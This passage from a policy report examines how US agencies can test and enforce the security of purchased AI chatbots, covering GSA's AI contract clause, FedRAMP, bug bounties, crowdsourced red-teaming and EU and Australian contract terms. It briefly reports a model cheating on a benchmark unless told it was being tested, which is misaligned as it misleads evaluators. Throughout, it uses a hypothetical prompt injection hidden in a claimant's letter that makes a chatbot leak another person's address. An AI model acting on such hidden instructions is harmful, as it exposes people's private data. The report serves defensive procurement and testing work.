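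Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side. Thirty days is enough to replay saved attacks on both and run a short round of new ones if the testers are already under contract. An agency that starts looking for a red team when the notice arrives will probably run out of time to test both versions.

Minor versions get only 15 days, and version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In peralice's small experiment, telling the model that it was in a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by 5.1. An agency that retested 5.2 lightly because it was a minor version might have got a misleadingly good result.

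The overlap ends when the vendor switches models. The March draft doesn't require the vendor to keep the old version for later tests, and Zava doesn't report such a requirement in the final clause. When the buried-letter attack appears in June, the agency may still be unable to run it against the model it accepted in December.

A reseller that doesn't control the model's retirement has weaker duties. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor once that is available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5. A reseller that used its full five business days would have left an agency with about 54 days to test the replacement. That is comfortable, but Anthropic chose the notice period, and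 the clause wouldn't have lengthened a shorter one. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down also on 30 November, so an agency that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests and change models at the same time.

### What happens after a failed test

The March draft would have let the government suspend use of a system until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems. The final clause allows suspension at any time. An agency needs this power to disconnect a system when withholding money isn't enough. When the researcher publishes the buried-letter attack on 15 June, the agency could take the chatbot offline that afternoon and settle any contract dispute later.

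The March draft doesn't stop the vendor's fee during a suspension, and no account of the final text mentions such a rule. Suppose the agency pays $3 million a year. If it pays in advance, a two-month suspension costs the vendor nothing immediately, while the public loses the service. If the agency pays monthly and its order stops the fee during a suspension for a security failure, the same two months cost the vendor $500,000, which gives it a strong reason to repair the chatbot quickly. The March draft also sets no deadline for repairs, so the agency would have to add one.

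The penalty for decommissioning costs is less useful for safety than it sounds. In the March draft, it applied only if the agency terminated the contract for breaking the unbiased AI principles. A politically neutral chatbot that leaked personal addresses would not have triggered it. The June draft included a cap, to be set as a percentage of the contract's value. It also required written notice to the vendor and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected order and, as Will describes it, applies the penalty to terminations for cause.

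The vendor's maximum liability on a $3 million order is $750,000, but agencies rarely end a contract for cause over one failed test. If they did so after one failed test in twenty, passing would save the vendor an average of $37,500. In the earlier model of the vendor's effort, where robustness is expensive and *k* is $2 million, this would raise its chance of passing by about two percentage points. Losing the rest of the contract may worry the vendor more than the liability.

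### The ban on refusals

The March draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar wording. Pullin and colleagues report that both provisions were gone in June. The June licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the features that the vendor sells commercially. The published accounts of the October text don't describe either provision returning.

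The ban would have made some safety tests hard to interpret. Red-teamers often count an attack as successful when the model does something its developer's policies forbid, such as writing a scam letter. A vendor whose chatbot wrote the letter could have said that the contract didn't allow the chatbot to refuse. The draft also required vendors to report any weakening of guardrails that affected lawful use. A vendor might have had to turn off a filter to comply with one paragraph and then report the change under another.

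The ban would have interfered less with tests for hijacking. If a letter contains a hidden instruction to release someone else's records, the chatbot should ignore it because it didn't come from the government, whatever the vendor's policies are. But if the vendor had fixed a weakness with a filter that also blocked some harmless requests, an official could have called the filter a discretionary policy. The ban did have one advantage for testers. Many models refuse to help write attacks, and the agency's own red team could have demanded that help. The agency can negotiate for that help separately and limit access to its testers.

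### What companies objected to

GSA gave companies more time to comment on the March draft after they complained about its scope, broad licence and ban on foreign AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that the ban would exclude whole classes of useful components even where the data stayed in a secure environment. GSA softened the ban in June, asking vendors to "maximize the use of" models under American control.

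*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the June draft drew over 75 comments, many of them about responsibility. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted vendors protected from liability when a model's developer refuses to cooperate. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause to apply mainly to companies that develop models. Nvidia argued that open-model publishers, who may never see government data, couldn't meet the obligations.

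GSA accepted much of this. Vendors now need to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use best efforts to vet them. They must make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately, rather than ensure that it follows the unbiased AI principles. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the change, saying it reflects "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use this vague phrase to reject a model they dislike.

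The companies were right that a reseller has limited control over a model. It can add filters or restrict what a chatbot may access, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to someone else. It does, however, choose which model to offer before it bids. When GSA replaces a firm duty with best efforts, it takes away the agency's remedy and removes a reason for the reseller to prefer a supplier that allows testing. An agency could restore both by asking bidders to show, before award, that their model supplier has agreed to the tests.

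The argument over open models also affects testing. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the agency could keep its own copy of the December version and attack it years later. That would settle many disputes about whether a flaw is old or new. Under the final clause, vendors don't have to pass on GSA's foreign-control requirements for models whose code and training data are also public, but they do for models with only public weights.

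### The clause gives a right but no budget

The March draft includes no money for testing or repairs, and no published account of the June or October versions describes such a term. Agencies have to pay their own testers, and vendors have to absorb the cost of interfaces, notices and parallel access or include it in their prices. Keeping the tests secret may also raise prices, since vendors will charge for the risk of a test they can't predict. Agencies that licensed chatbots for a dollar or less under GSA's OneGov deals, described by FedScoop, have almost no payment to withhold.

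A vendor gains nothing under the clause by finding a new attack before the government does. If it finds one that an update made possible, it may have to send a notice that leads to suspension. The clause would work better if the contract also paid for red-teaming as a line item and didn't count flaws against the vendor when it reports and repairs them.

### Shared testing on USAi

Most agencies don't employ people who can write new attacks on language models. GSA may be able to help through USAi, a platform it launched in August 2025 that lets federal employees try AI models from several companies. GSA offers it to agencies for free and describes it as an "evaluation suite" for comparing models before buying them. USAi also has dashboards that track use and performance.

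In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, the government centre that ran the AgentDojo hijacking tests. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help GSA develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in users' real work. They plan to develop guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. Neither appears to have published evaluation results from the partnership yet.

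A central team makes sense because many attacks transfer between models and agencies. If CAISI found the buried-letter attack on one chatbot, it could send it that week to every agency with a similar system, and each could run it through the interface that the GSA clause provides for. But the announcement doesn't mention red-teaming after deployment. Its plans for that stage concern performance, and a chatbot can become faster and more accurate while remaining just as easy to hijack. Tests on USAi would also miss weaknesses that come from an agency's own connections, such as the database of claimants' addresses, so each agency would still have to try the attacks CAISI found on its own system.

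### What FedRAMP already does for cloud services

Civilian agencies had a system of repeated security checks long before they had chatbots. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, began in 2011. It reviews the security of cloud services, which, like hosted chatbots, run on the provider's computers. Agencies can reuse one another's reviews, but each still issues its own authorization to operate.

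Under the traditional rules, a provider scans its systems for known flaws at least once a month and gives its government customers the results and a list of unrepaired flaws. It has 30 days to repair a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. Every year an independent assessor, whom the provider usually pays, checks some of the security controls and runs a penetration test.

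This gives agencies the repair deadlines that GSA's AI clause lacks. FedRAMP also puts more of the provider's money at risk than a single contract can, because a provider that persistently misses deadlines can lose its authorization and, with it, much of its federal business. If that business earns $20 million in profit, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing it costs the provider $200,000 on average, several times the expected decommissioning penalty in the earlier example.

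The monthly scans look for problems such as unpatched software and badly configured databases. They wouldn't detect an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter, so the benefits chatbot could pass every scan and still reveal another person's address. Penetration testers follow prescribed routes, such as phishing the provider's staff or crossing from one customer's data into another's. FedRAMP added red-team exercises for services at its moderate and high security levels, but these imitate conventional intruders.

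FedRAMP has a sensible way to handle flaws that a provider can't simply repair. If another company must supply the repair, the provider records the dependency and keeps checking for progress. If a repair would break the service, the provider can ask officials to accept the risk, but must explain how it is reducing that risk. Both situations are common with AI. A reseller could record that it is waiting for a repair from the model's developer, and meanwhile stop the chatbot from opening claimants' records. Officials would then know about the weakness and could decide whether to keep using the system.

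GSA has been redesigning FedRAMP since March 2025 under the name FedRAMP 20x. The redesign replaces much of the written documentation with security indicators that software can check automatically and often. It relies more on regular reports to customers and less on advance approval of each change. In August 2025, GSA gave AI chat services priority so vendors could bring them to agencies sooner. Faster approval helps if it lets agencies use better models, but it also leaves less time for adversarial testing before a system goes into use.

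The redesigned rules on vulnerabilities could help. They put more weight on whether an attacker can reach a flaw from the internet and is likely to exploit it, and less on a generic severity score. A working attack on a public chatbot would rank high on both counts. If GSA explicitly treated a repeatable hijacking attack as a vulnerability, the vendor would have to fix the flaw or reduce the danger by a deadline, and the agency wouldn't first have to prove a breach of contract.

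## What do bug bounties buy, and at what price?

An agency without its own red team can use a bug bounty to pay outsiders who find new attacks. The programme pays for each valid flaw they report, however many hours it took to find, so it seems to suit red-teaming after delivery.

### From a report to a payment

Suppose the benefits agency offers a bounty on its chatbot. It first sets a scope, meaning the systems people may attack and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A trick that reveals another claimant's record might be in scope, while one that makes the chatbot write a rude poem might not. The agency also sets rules, such as using only invented claimants. According to the U.S. Army's *Latest Hack the Army bug bounty wraps up, increasing network security*, participants in the Pentagon's bounties receive legal consent to hack the listed systems and undergo background checks. Before testing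 internal systems, they must also prove their citizenship, and they usually have to work through a connection that records what they do.

Someone has to sort the reports a bounty brings in. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software has many billions of installations, ran a bounty for years. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's lead developer, describes how seven experienced maintainers handled three or four reports a week. They usually replied within an hour, then spent hours to days checking the claim. Most reports were wrong or described ordinary bugs. For the few real vulnerabilities, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity, from low to critical, and worked out a first patch before the team published the flaw.

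Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, and the amount depends on the flaw's severity. This payment doesn't cover repairs, so if the contract doesn't require the vendor to repair what outsiders find, the agency will have paid for a list of flaws it can't fix.

Under a vulnerability disclosure policy, a more modest option, an organisation promises to receive reports and handle them properly, usually without paying for them. The *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2024*, from Senator Warner's office, explains that a directive from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, already requires civilian agencies to have one. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes* (2026) counts 58,981 submissions to the Pentagon's programme since its launch. Over half of them (31,835) were actionable, compared with 12% of the reports in the Pentagon's first bounty.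 People who expect no money have less reason to send weak reports, although "actionable" may also be a looser standard than the one used for the bounty.

Paying for reports brings attention to a system at a chosen time. The Pentagon did this for one week in 2022 through a challenge called Hack U.S., and 267 people sent 648 reports, according to Security Affairs' *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge*. That is roughly five times the weekly average for the Pentagon's disclosure programme since its launch, and about half of the participants were new to the programme. The Pentagon paid $110,000 in rewards and bonuses. A disclosure policy can also work badly without outsiders noticing. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the department's disclosure programme was "not fully effective".

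### The price of a flaw at the Pentagon and Homeland Security

The first federal bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran in spring 2016 on a few of the department's public websites. The Pentagon hired HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. According to a Department of Defense account, 1,410 people signed up and the first report arrived after 13 minutes. Participants sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws that nobody else had reported.

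The contract cost $150,000, and about half went to the hackers. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by USDS, the government's in-house technology team, puts the cost at less than $1,100 for each of the 138 flaws found. The Pentagon estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost over $1 million, but nobody carried out that audit, so the saving is a guess. Earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws, which is better evidence for the bounty.

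Reports on later challenges also include what the hackers received, but not what the agencies paid the companies that ran the challenges (Kovacs, SecurityWeek; Inside Defense; MeriTalk; CyberScoop, *Hackers find 122 vulnerabilities*).

| Challenge | Participants | Valid flaws | Paid to hackers | Paid per valid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | 1,410 | 138 | About $75,000 | $540 |
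| Hack the Army, 2016 | 371 | 118 | About $100,000 | $850 |
| Hack the Air Force, 2017 | 272 | 207 | $130,000 | $630 |
| Hack the Army 2.0, 2019 | 52 | 146 | $275,000 | $1,880 |
| Hack DHS, first phase, 2021–22 | Over 450 | 122 | $125,600 | $1,030 |

Homeland Security rated 27 of its 122 flaws critical and offered up to $5,000 per flaw, according to Nextgov's *‘Hack DHS’ Program Identifies 122 Vulnerabilities Across Networks* (2022). Hack the Army 2.0 had the fewest participants and paid the most per flaw. Its participants found almost three flaws each on average, while Hack the Pentagon turned up one for every ten people who signed up. The Army may have paid more because its hackers were better or because they found worse flaws. One hacker earned $20,000 for a single report.

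These prices leave out much of the cost. In the one case with a known total, the full contract cost twice as much as the bounties. The contract price also excludes repairs. The Pentagon kept a team on standby to fix flaws as reports came in, worked with its existing vendors on the fixes, and held daily calls with everyone involved. It also had lawyers settle whether government employees could collect bounties.

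These figures also leave out the hackers' unpaid work. USDS's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017) reports that 80 vetted researchers spent more than 2,500 hours on an internal file-transfer system in a separate challenge run by the security company Synack. At an assumed $100 an hour, their labour was worth more than $250,000. A bounty looks cheap partly because most participants earn nothing. The $75,000 in Hack the Pentagon comes to $53 for each person who signed up. That may be enough for people who want practice or recognition, but an agency can't count on specialists in attacking AI to work on those terms every few months.

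Some officials justify these programmes by the breaches they prevented, but the savings estimates deserve little weight. The Pentagon runs a voluntary disclosure programme for its contractors. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the director said the pilot's 403 actionable reports saved $61 million, at $4.3 million per breach, which implies about 14 avoided breaches. Slides from an AFCEA event put the savings from 128 repairs in 2025 at about $1.3 billion, by assuming that each repair prevented an average $10.22 million breach. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte* puts savings for the same year at $97.7 million. It also lists 29 unsuccessful attempts at mitigation, so a valid report doesn't guarantee a repair.

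The Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* defines a bounty as a "time-boxed assessment", and the Air Force challenge lasted 24 days. A single challenge therefore tests a system only at one point in time, though it does so better than most tests. The standing contract that followed the first challenge is more useful for continued testing. It let any part of the department order a new round without starting a new procurement, and an agency could use a similar contract to order a round whenever its vendor changes the model.

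### Crowdsourced red-teaming of AI at the Pentagon

The Pentagon applied bug bounties to language models in 2024. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) describes a $24,000 contest, open from 29 January to 27 February, to find bias against legally protected groups in an open-source chatbot. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, scored the entries. The Pentagon promised a second contest soon afterwards.

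The winner, a security researcher named Keith, describes the bounty in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a final round, where most of the money went to the top three. Keith submitted 150 findings. The judges had no settled way of deciding what counted as bias. They rejected some answers because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely". About a dozen of Keith's findings moved from accepted to "Not Applicable" after Keith asked the judges to correct a priority rating.

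A fixed prize pot keeps the agency's cost down, but it makes the programme a tournament, so another finding is worth very little to a participant who is clearly outside the top three. Inconsistent sorting of submissions weakens the incentive further, because people won't spend a weekend on a subtle flaw if they can't predict whether the judges will count it.

In a later exercise on military medicine, over 200 clinicians and health analysts used fictional patients to test three well-known models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They produced over 800 findings of what the Pentagon called "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*. Because these flaws were described as potential, the 800 findings are better compared with the 1,189 reports in Hack the Pentagon than with its 138 valid flaws.

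When officials announced the results in January 2025, they promised test datasets for judging future vendors and a playbook for other parts of the department. Neither appears to be public, and no contract change is publicly known. The Pentagon sensibly hid the models' names during the exercise to avoid biasing participants, but it also declined to identify the models afterwards, so other buyers of the same models couldn't act on the findings. A later benchmarking proposal from the Federation of American Scientists still described the Pentagon as lacking standardised, enforceable AI safety benchmarks.

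The Pentagon made no stronger commitment for the 2024 contest. It said only that it "may consider" the outcome as a basis for research and policy, HSToday reports. Neither exercise seems to have given a vendor a deadline or put any of the vendor's money at risk. Both are weak evidence that crowdsourced findings lead to repairs, though they may have taught officials a good deal about chatbots.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian pilot run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in autumn 2024. It enrolled 457 members of the public to attack three models set up as a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide that was meant to avoid spoilers. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 best performers to attack office software in person. The owners of that software had applied to take part, so they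 at least wanted to hear the results. The pilot suggests an improvement for agencies, which could write the exercise into the contract to get the same attention from a reluctant vendor.

### What AI companies pay for

AI companies run their own bounties, mostly for failures more dangerous than a leaked address. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude with extra filters against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. That is about $15 an hour, far less than a professional red team would charge.

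In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Google began a bounty for its AI products that October, with rewards of up to $30,000. It paid for attacks that made a product do something harmful, such as take an unauthorised action in a user's account, but not for jailbreaks.

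The benefits agency gains from these programs when the vendor uses the findings to improve the shared model. But the vendor decides the scope, which may exclude an attack that works only through the agency's database of claimants. A nondisclosure agreement can also keep the agency from learning about a flaw in a model it is already using. Findings from public competitions reach more people. According to NIST, several leading AI companies helped CAISI and the UK AISI analyse the attacks from the 2026 Gray Swan competition, so the findings reached both governments and developers.

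### Flaws that don't fit a bounty

An ordinary bounty works best when one demonstration proves the flaw, which is rarely possible with bias. Keith showed the Pentagon's judges that the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which would almost never happen by chance. But a model that answers consistently will repeat any choice, fair or unfair. To prove bias, a tester has to change only the protected characteristic and keep everything else constant, and Keith's method developed in that direction. If a model prefers the man in 55% of otherwise identical pairs, a tester needs about 800 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. A bounty that pays per example would reward testers for submitting individual screenshots rather than for running the careful experiment the agency needs.

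Weaknesses are also hard to repair. Keith told the model to choose a diverse group for a medical study, and it still favoured young men. Keith concluded that developers can't remove such bias with hidden instructions and would have to change the training data, which is slow and expensive. Repairs against attacks can fail too, because a vendor can block the exact wording of the buried letter and leave thousands of rewordings that work. If the agency pays for every variant, it can spend its whole budget on one weakness. If it pays only for the first, nobody has a reason to check whether the repair stops the others. The agency would do better to pay once for the weakness and again if someone breaks the repair.

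Customers of the same model also share its flaws. If ten agencies each pay $5,000 for the same attack, taxpayers spend $50,000 on one discovery. If only one agency pays, the other nine benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Shared flaws are also harder to disclose. A software project can publish a flaw together with the corrected version, but once someone publishes an attack on a shared model, criminals can use it against every customer until the developer changes the model.

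### More reports than people can check

AI has made flaws in ordinary software much easier to find, and few projects have seen more of this than curl. It received so many AI-written reports of invented flaws during 2025 and early 2026 that it closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The junk reports then disappeared, but by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the AI boom, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). By October, every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026).

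Removing the money may not be what improved the reports, because the models were also getting better and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Google's experience, however, suggests that payment does affect the quality of reports. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google still paid for flaws in its open-source software until 1 October 2026, when it stopped accepting them because most automated submissions were invalid. Google had spent months praising AI for finding bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Outsiders can still earn money by fixing Google's code through a separate programme that pays for security improvements.

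Real flaws take time to check too. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl developer Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes him in May saying that his wife had become worried about his working hours. In October, curl began handling all but serious flaws in public so that more people could help. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws.

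A simple formula shows why this matters for a bounty. Let *b* be the payment for a valid flaw, *h* the hours needed to check each report, *w* the cost of an hour of staff time, and *v* the share of reports that are valid. Before any repair, each valid flaw costs

*b* + *hw*/*v*

With a $1,000 bounty, eight hours per report, $100 an hour and 15% valid reports, a flaw costs about $6,300. If only 5% are valid, it costs $17,000. The bounty itself is a small part of either figure, so cutting it would save little. (These inputs are illustrative, apart from the 15%.)

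In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that searches open-source code with AI, sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. They confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unfixed two weeks later. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

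AI tools can work better when skilled people use them. Engineers at the security company Aisle found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person ever, and wrote dozens of improvements to the code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) has only praise for the cooperation. Their work looks more like a long engagement with a good red team than an open bounty.

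A bounty on a chatbot could avoid some of curl's trouble. Someone has to judge whether a strange piece of code is dangerous, but a program can replay an attack on a chatbot and check whether the chatbot prints a planted fake address. If that cuts the checking time from eight hours to half an hour, the cost per valid flaw in the example falls from $6,300 to about $1,300. However, confirmed curl flaws are usually quick to fix, according to Stenberg, but a confirmed weakness in a model may have no complete fix.

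Cheap AI attacks also weaken the case for starting with a bounty. The agency can run automated attacks itself and pay outsiders only for the flaws those attacks miss. It shouldn't wait long, because criminals can use the same tools.

### Bills on reports to contractors

The directive on disclosure policies binds civilian agencies, but an agency may have no power to invite outsiders to test a hosted chatbot, because it runs on the vendor's computers. Defence contractors can join the Pentagon's voluntary programme, described in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DIB-Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. The programme received only 231 reports in 2025.

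The U.S. Congress' *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025* (2025), H.R. 872, would require many contractors to adopt such policies. OMB would have 180 days to recommend changes to federal contract rules so that covered contractors adopt a policy consistent with NIST's guidelines. The Pentagon would have to address its own contract rules. The House passed the bill in March 2025, and CongressDocket's *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025* showed no later action as of June 2026. Senators Mark Warner and James Lankford got an earlier version through committee in 2024, but the full Senate didn't vote on it. They tried again in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors*.

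The bill would help the researcher who discovers the buried-letter attack, because the vendor would have to provide somewhere to report it. The bill would be less useful for bias or bad advice, which a vendor could say are not security vulnerabilities. It also wouldn't pay anyone to look for the attack, so a vendor could comply fully and receive no reports about its chatbot for years.

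## What testing terms do other governments put in AI contracts?

An agency can learn about a flaw through a bounty or disclosure policy, but it still needs a contract that makes the vendor repair it. The European Union and Australia have published model terms that cover testing after delivery, and the UK Ministry of Defence has internal rules on the subject. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local agencies, has a template vendor agreement. *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public buyers, lists this template alongside the EU and Australian texts.

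A buyer attaches the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to its main contract as a schedule. The clauses cover systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a light version covers other systems. A chatbot that only answers questions may need only the light version, but an agency can choose the stricter one.

Australia published version 2.0 of its AI model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. Later that year the government released a complete contract that builds on them, according to techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*. The contract, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, is for AI that runs on the vendor's or another company's servers. It covers price and acceptance as well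 as testing, so it deals with money in much more detail than the EU clauses.

The British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It is a directive to the ministry's own staff and contains no clauses for a vendor to sign. The table's British column relies on *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

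| Question | EU clauses for high-risk AI | Australian cloud template | UK defence directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test after delivery? | The buyer, or an auditor it appoints | The buyer; the vendor must also test | Officials must see that someone monitors performance |
| How often, or after what event? | Once per calendar year or after a "substantial modification" | No limit on the buyer's own tests; acceptance tests apply again after each modification or repair | "At an appropriate rate", and whenever a model is modified |
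| Who pays? | The buyer always pays the auditor; it also pays the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach | Each side bears its own audit costs; the vendor normally pays for repairs | No concrete contract term yet |
| What must the vendor repair, and by when? | Defects in the audit report, within a reasonable time the buyer sets | Faults, within a number of business days the buyer fills in | No concrete contract term yet |
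| What happens to the money if it doesn't? | The vendor is in default; the main contract decides the rest | The buyer can recover the cost of repairs by others, and can cut the price if the vendor misses agreed service levels | No concrete contract term yet |

### A yearly audit or a new acceptance test

During an EU audit, the vendor must hand over information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. A red-team exercise should also qualify, because the clause covers any "other type of inspection", though the listed duties seem better suited to a check of records. The buyer would have to negotiate separately for an interface for running thousands of attacks. In its clause, the US General Services Administration does ask vendors to make best efforts to provide one.

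Suppose the benefits agency uses its yearly audit in February. When the buried-letter attack appears on 15 June, the vendor hasn't changed the model, so the agency can't demand another audit until January. It can still try the attack on its own chatbot and tell the vendor the result. Another clause requires the vendor to take corrective action immediately once it has reason to think the system doesn't conform. But the vendor can then refuse to let auditors check whether the repair also stops reworded versions of the letter.

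The vendor also has some control over what counts as a substantial modification. A change qualifies only if the vendor did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment, which the vendor carries out itself, and if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A vendor that lists regular model upgrades as planned changes could therefore replace the model without giving the agency a right to a new audit. The agency may also have to do much of the audit's work before it can show that it is entitled to the audit, because it needs to test a change to learn whether the change affects compliance.

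The EU clauses give the buyer a stronger case that a new attack reveals a breach. The vendor must keep the system in line with the clauses' essential requirements from delivery until the contract ends, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the flaw already existed in December. One requirement is an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity. An annex also calls for resilience against outsiders who exploit the system's vulnerabilities, and mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A vendor could still argue that its level was appropriate because every chatbot yields to some hidden instruction. The buyer has to fill in the annex, so it could settle the argument by including a maximum attack success rate.

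Under Australia's contract template, the buyer may test at any time, and every modification has to meet the same acceptance testing requirements as the original system. The template defines modifications broadly to include upgrades, retraining, changes to a model's parameters and corrections of errors, whether or not the vendor planned them or thinks they matter. Switching off step-by-step reasoning to save money would probably count. The buyer also gives up less by accepting a system than it would under ordinary US terms, because acceptance under the template doesn't waive the buyer's rights.

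Acceptance testing is optional in the template, and repeating the tests after an update is only useful if the original tests were good. If a buyer's December tests included no attacks, the repeated tests won't either. Even if the December tests did include attacks, the agency still needs new ones written for the new model. It can ask for this because the vendor must comply with reasonable requests for more testing.

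The template treats a system as accepted if the agency doesn't respond within a set period, which is 20 business days by default on the government's digital marketplace. A busy agency without testers could therefore accept several new models in a row by not responding.

The vendor must announce each modification at least 90 days before it takes effect. That gives the agency plenty of time to hire a red team, but the rule needs an exception for urgent repairs. Correcting an error counts as a modification, and the marketplace's default deadline for repairing a fault is five business days. Read literally, the template could require the vendor to repair the buried-letter flaw within a week and also give 90 days' notice first. A sensible vendor and agency would agree to ignore the notice period, but they would do better to exempt security repairs in writing and test them afterwards.

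Resellers may be unable to give 90 days' notice. Anthropic gave developers only 61 days' notice before retiring its version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a reseller could not have given 90 days even by passing the notice on immediately. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and requiring 90 days' notice of every small change may be such a demand. An agency could ask for 90 days only when the vendor controls the change, and otherwise require the vendor to pass on the developer's notice immediately.

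The template also has an optional clause that requires the vendor to keep a set number of earlier versions for a set period, log the main differences between them and switch back to one on request. The agency could then run June's attack on the model it accepted in December to find out whether the flaw was already there. It could also return to the older version if an update made the chatbot easier to attack. However, the clause appears only in the terms for systems that the vendor builds or adapts for the buyer. An agency buying a standard product would have to copy the clause into its contract, and a reseller could agree to it only if the model's developer kept the old version running.

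### What failure costs the vendor

An EU vendor is automatically in default if it misses the buyer's deadline for fixing defects listed in an audit report. The clauses contain no holdback or price reduction, so the financial consequences depend on the main contract and national law. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions, which could worry a vendor with other government customers more than a small penalty would.

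A buyer should also correct the wording of the repair duty. Read literally, the duty applies only when the vendor has broken its obligations "under this article", which is the article on audits. The surrounding text suggests that the drafters meant the clauses as a whole, but a vendor could rely on the literal reading.

The rule on audit costs gives the vendor a small reward for passing. If helping the auditors costs the vendor $40,000, passing is worth $40,000, because the buyer reimburses that cost only if the audit finds no breach. In the earlier model of the vendor's effort, with *k* at $2 million, this raises the vendor's chance of passing by two percentage points. The rule also gives the buyer a reason to look for trivial breaches, such as an out-of-date document, because any breach of the clauses releases it from reimbursing the vendor. Letting the buyer withhold reimbursement only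 for serious breaches would remove that incentive.

The Australian template can put much more money at risk. The buyer owes nothing for any period when it can't use the service as intended because of a security incident or the vendor's work to prevent or repair one, and it can recover any money it has already paid for that period. If a failed test led to the two-month suspension in the earlier example, the vendor would lose $500,000. In the same model, the prospect of that loss raises the vendor's chance of passing by 25 percentage points, compared with two points under the EU rule.

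A vendor might dispute this if the agency itself shut down the chatbot. The template lets the buyer stop the system immediately with a "circuit breaker", and the vendor could say that the agency's decision, rather than a security incident, prevented the chatbot's use. The agency should specify that the fee stops whenever it shuts down the system after a failed security test.

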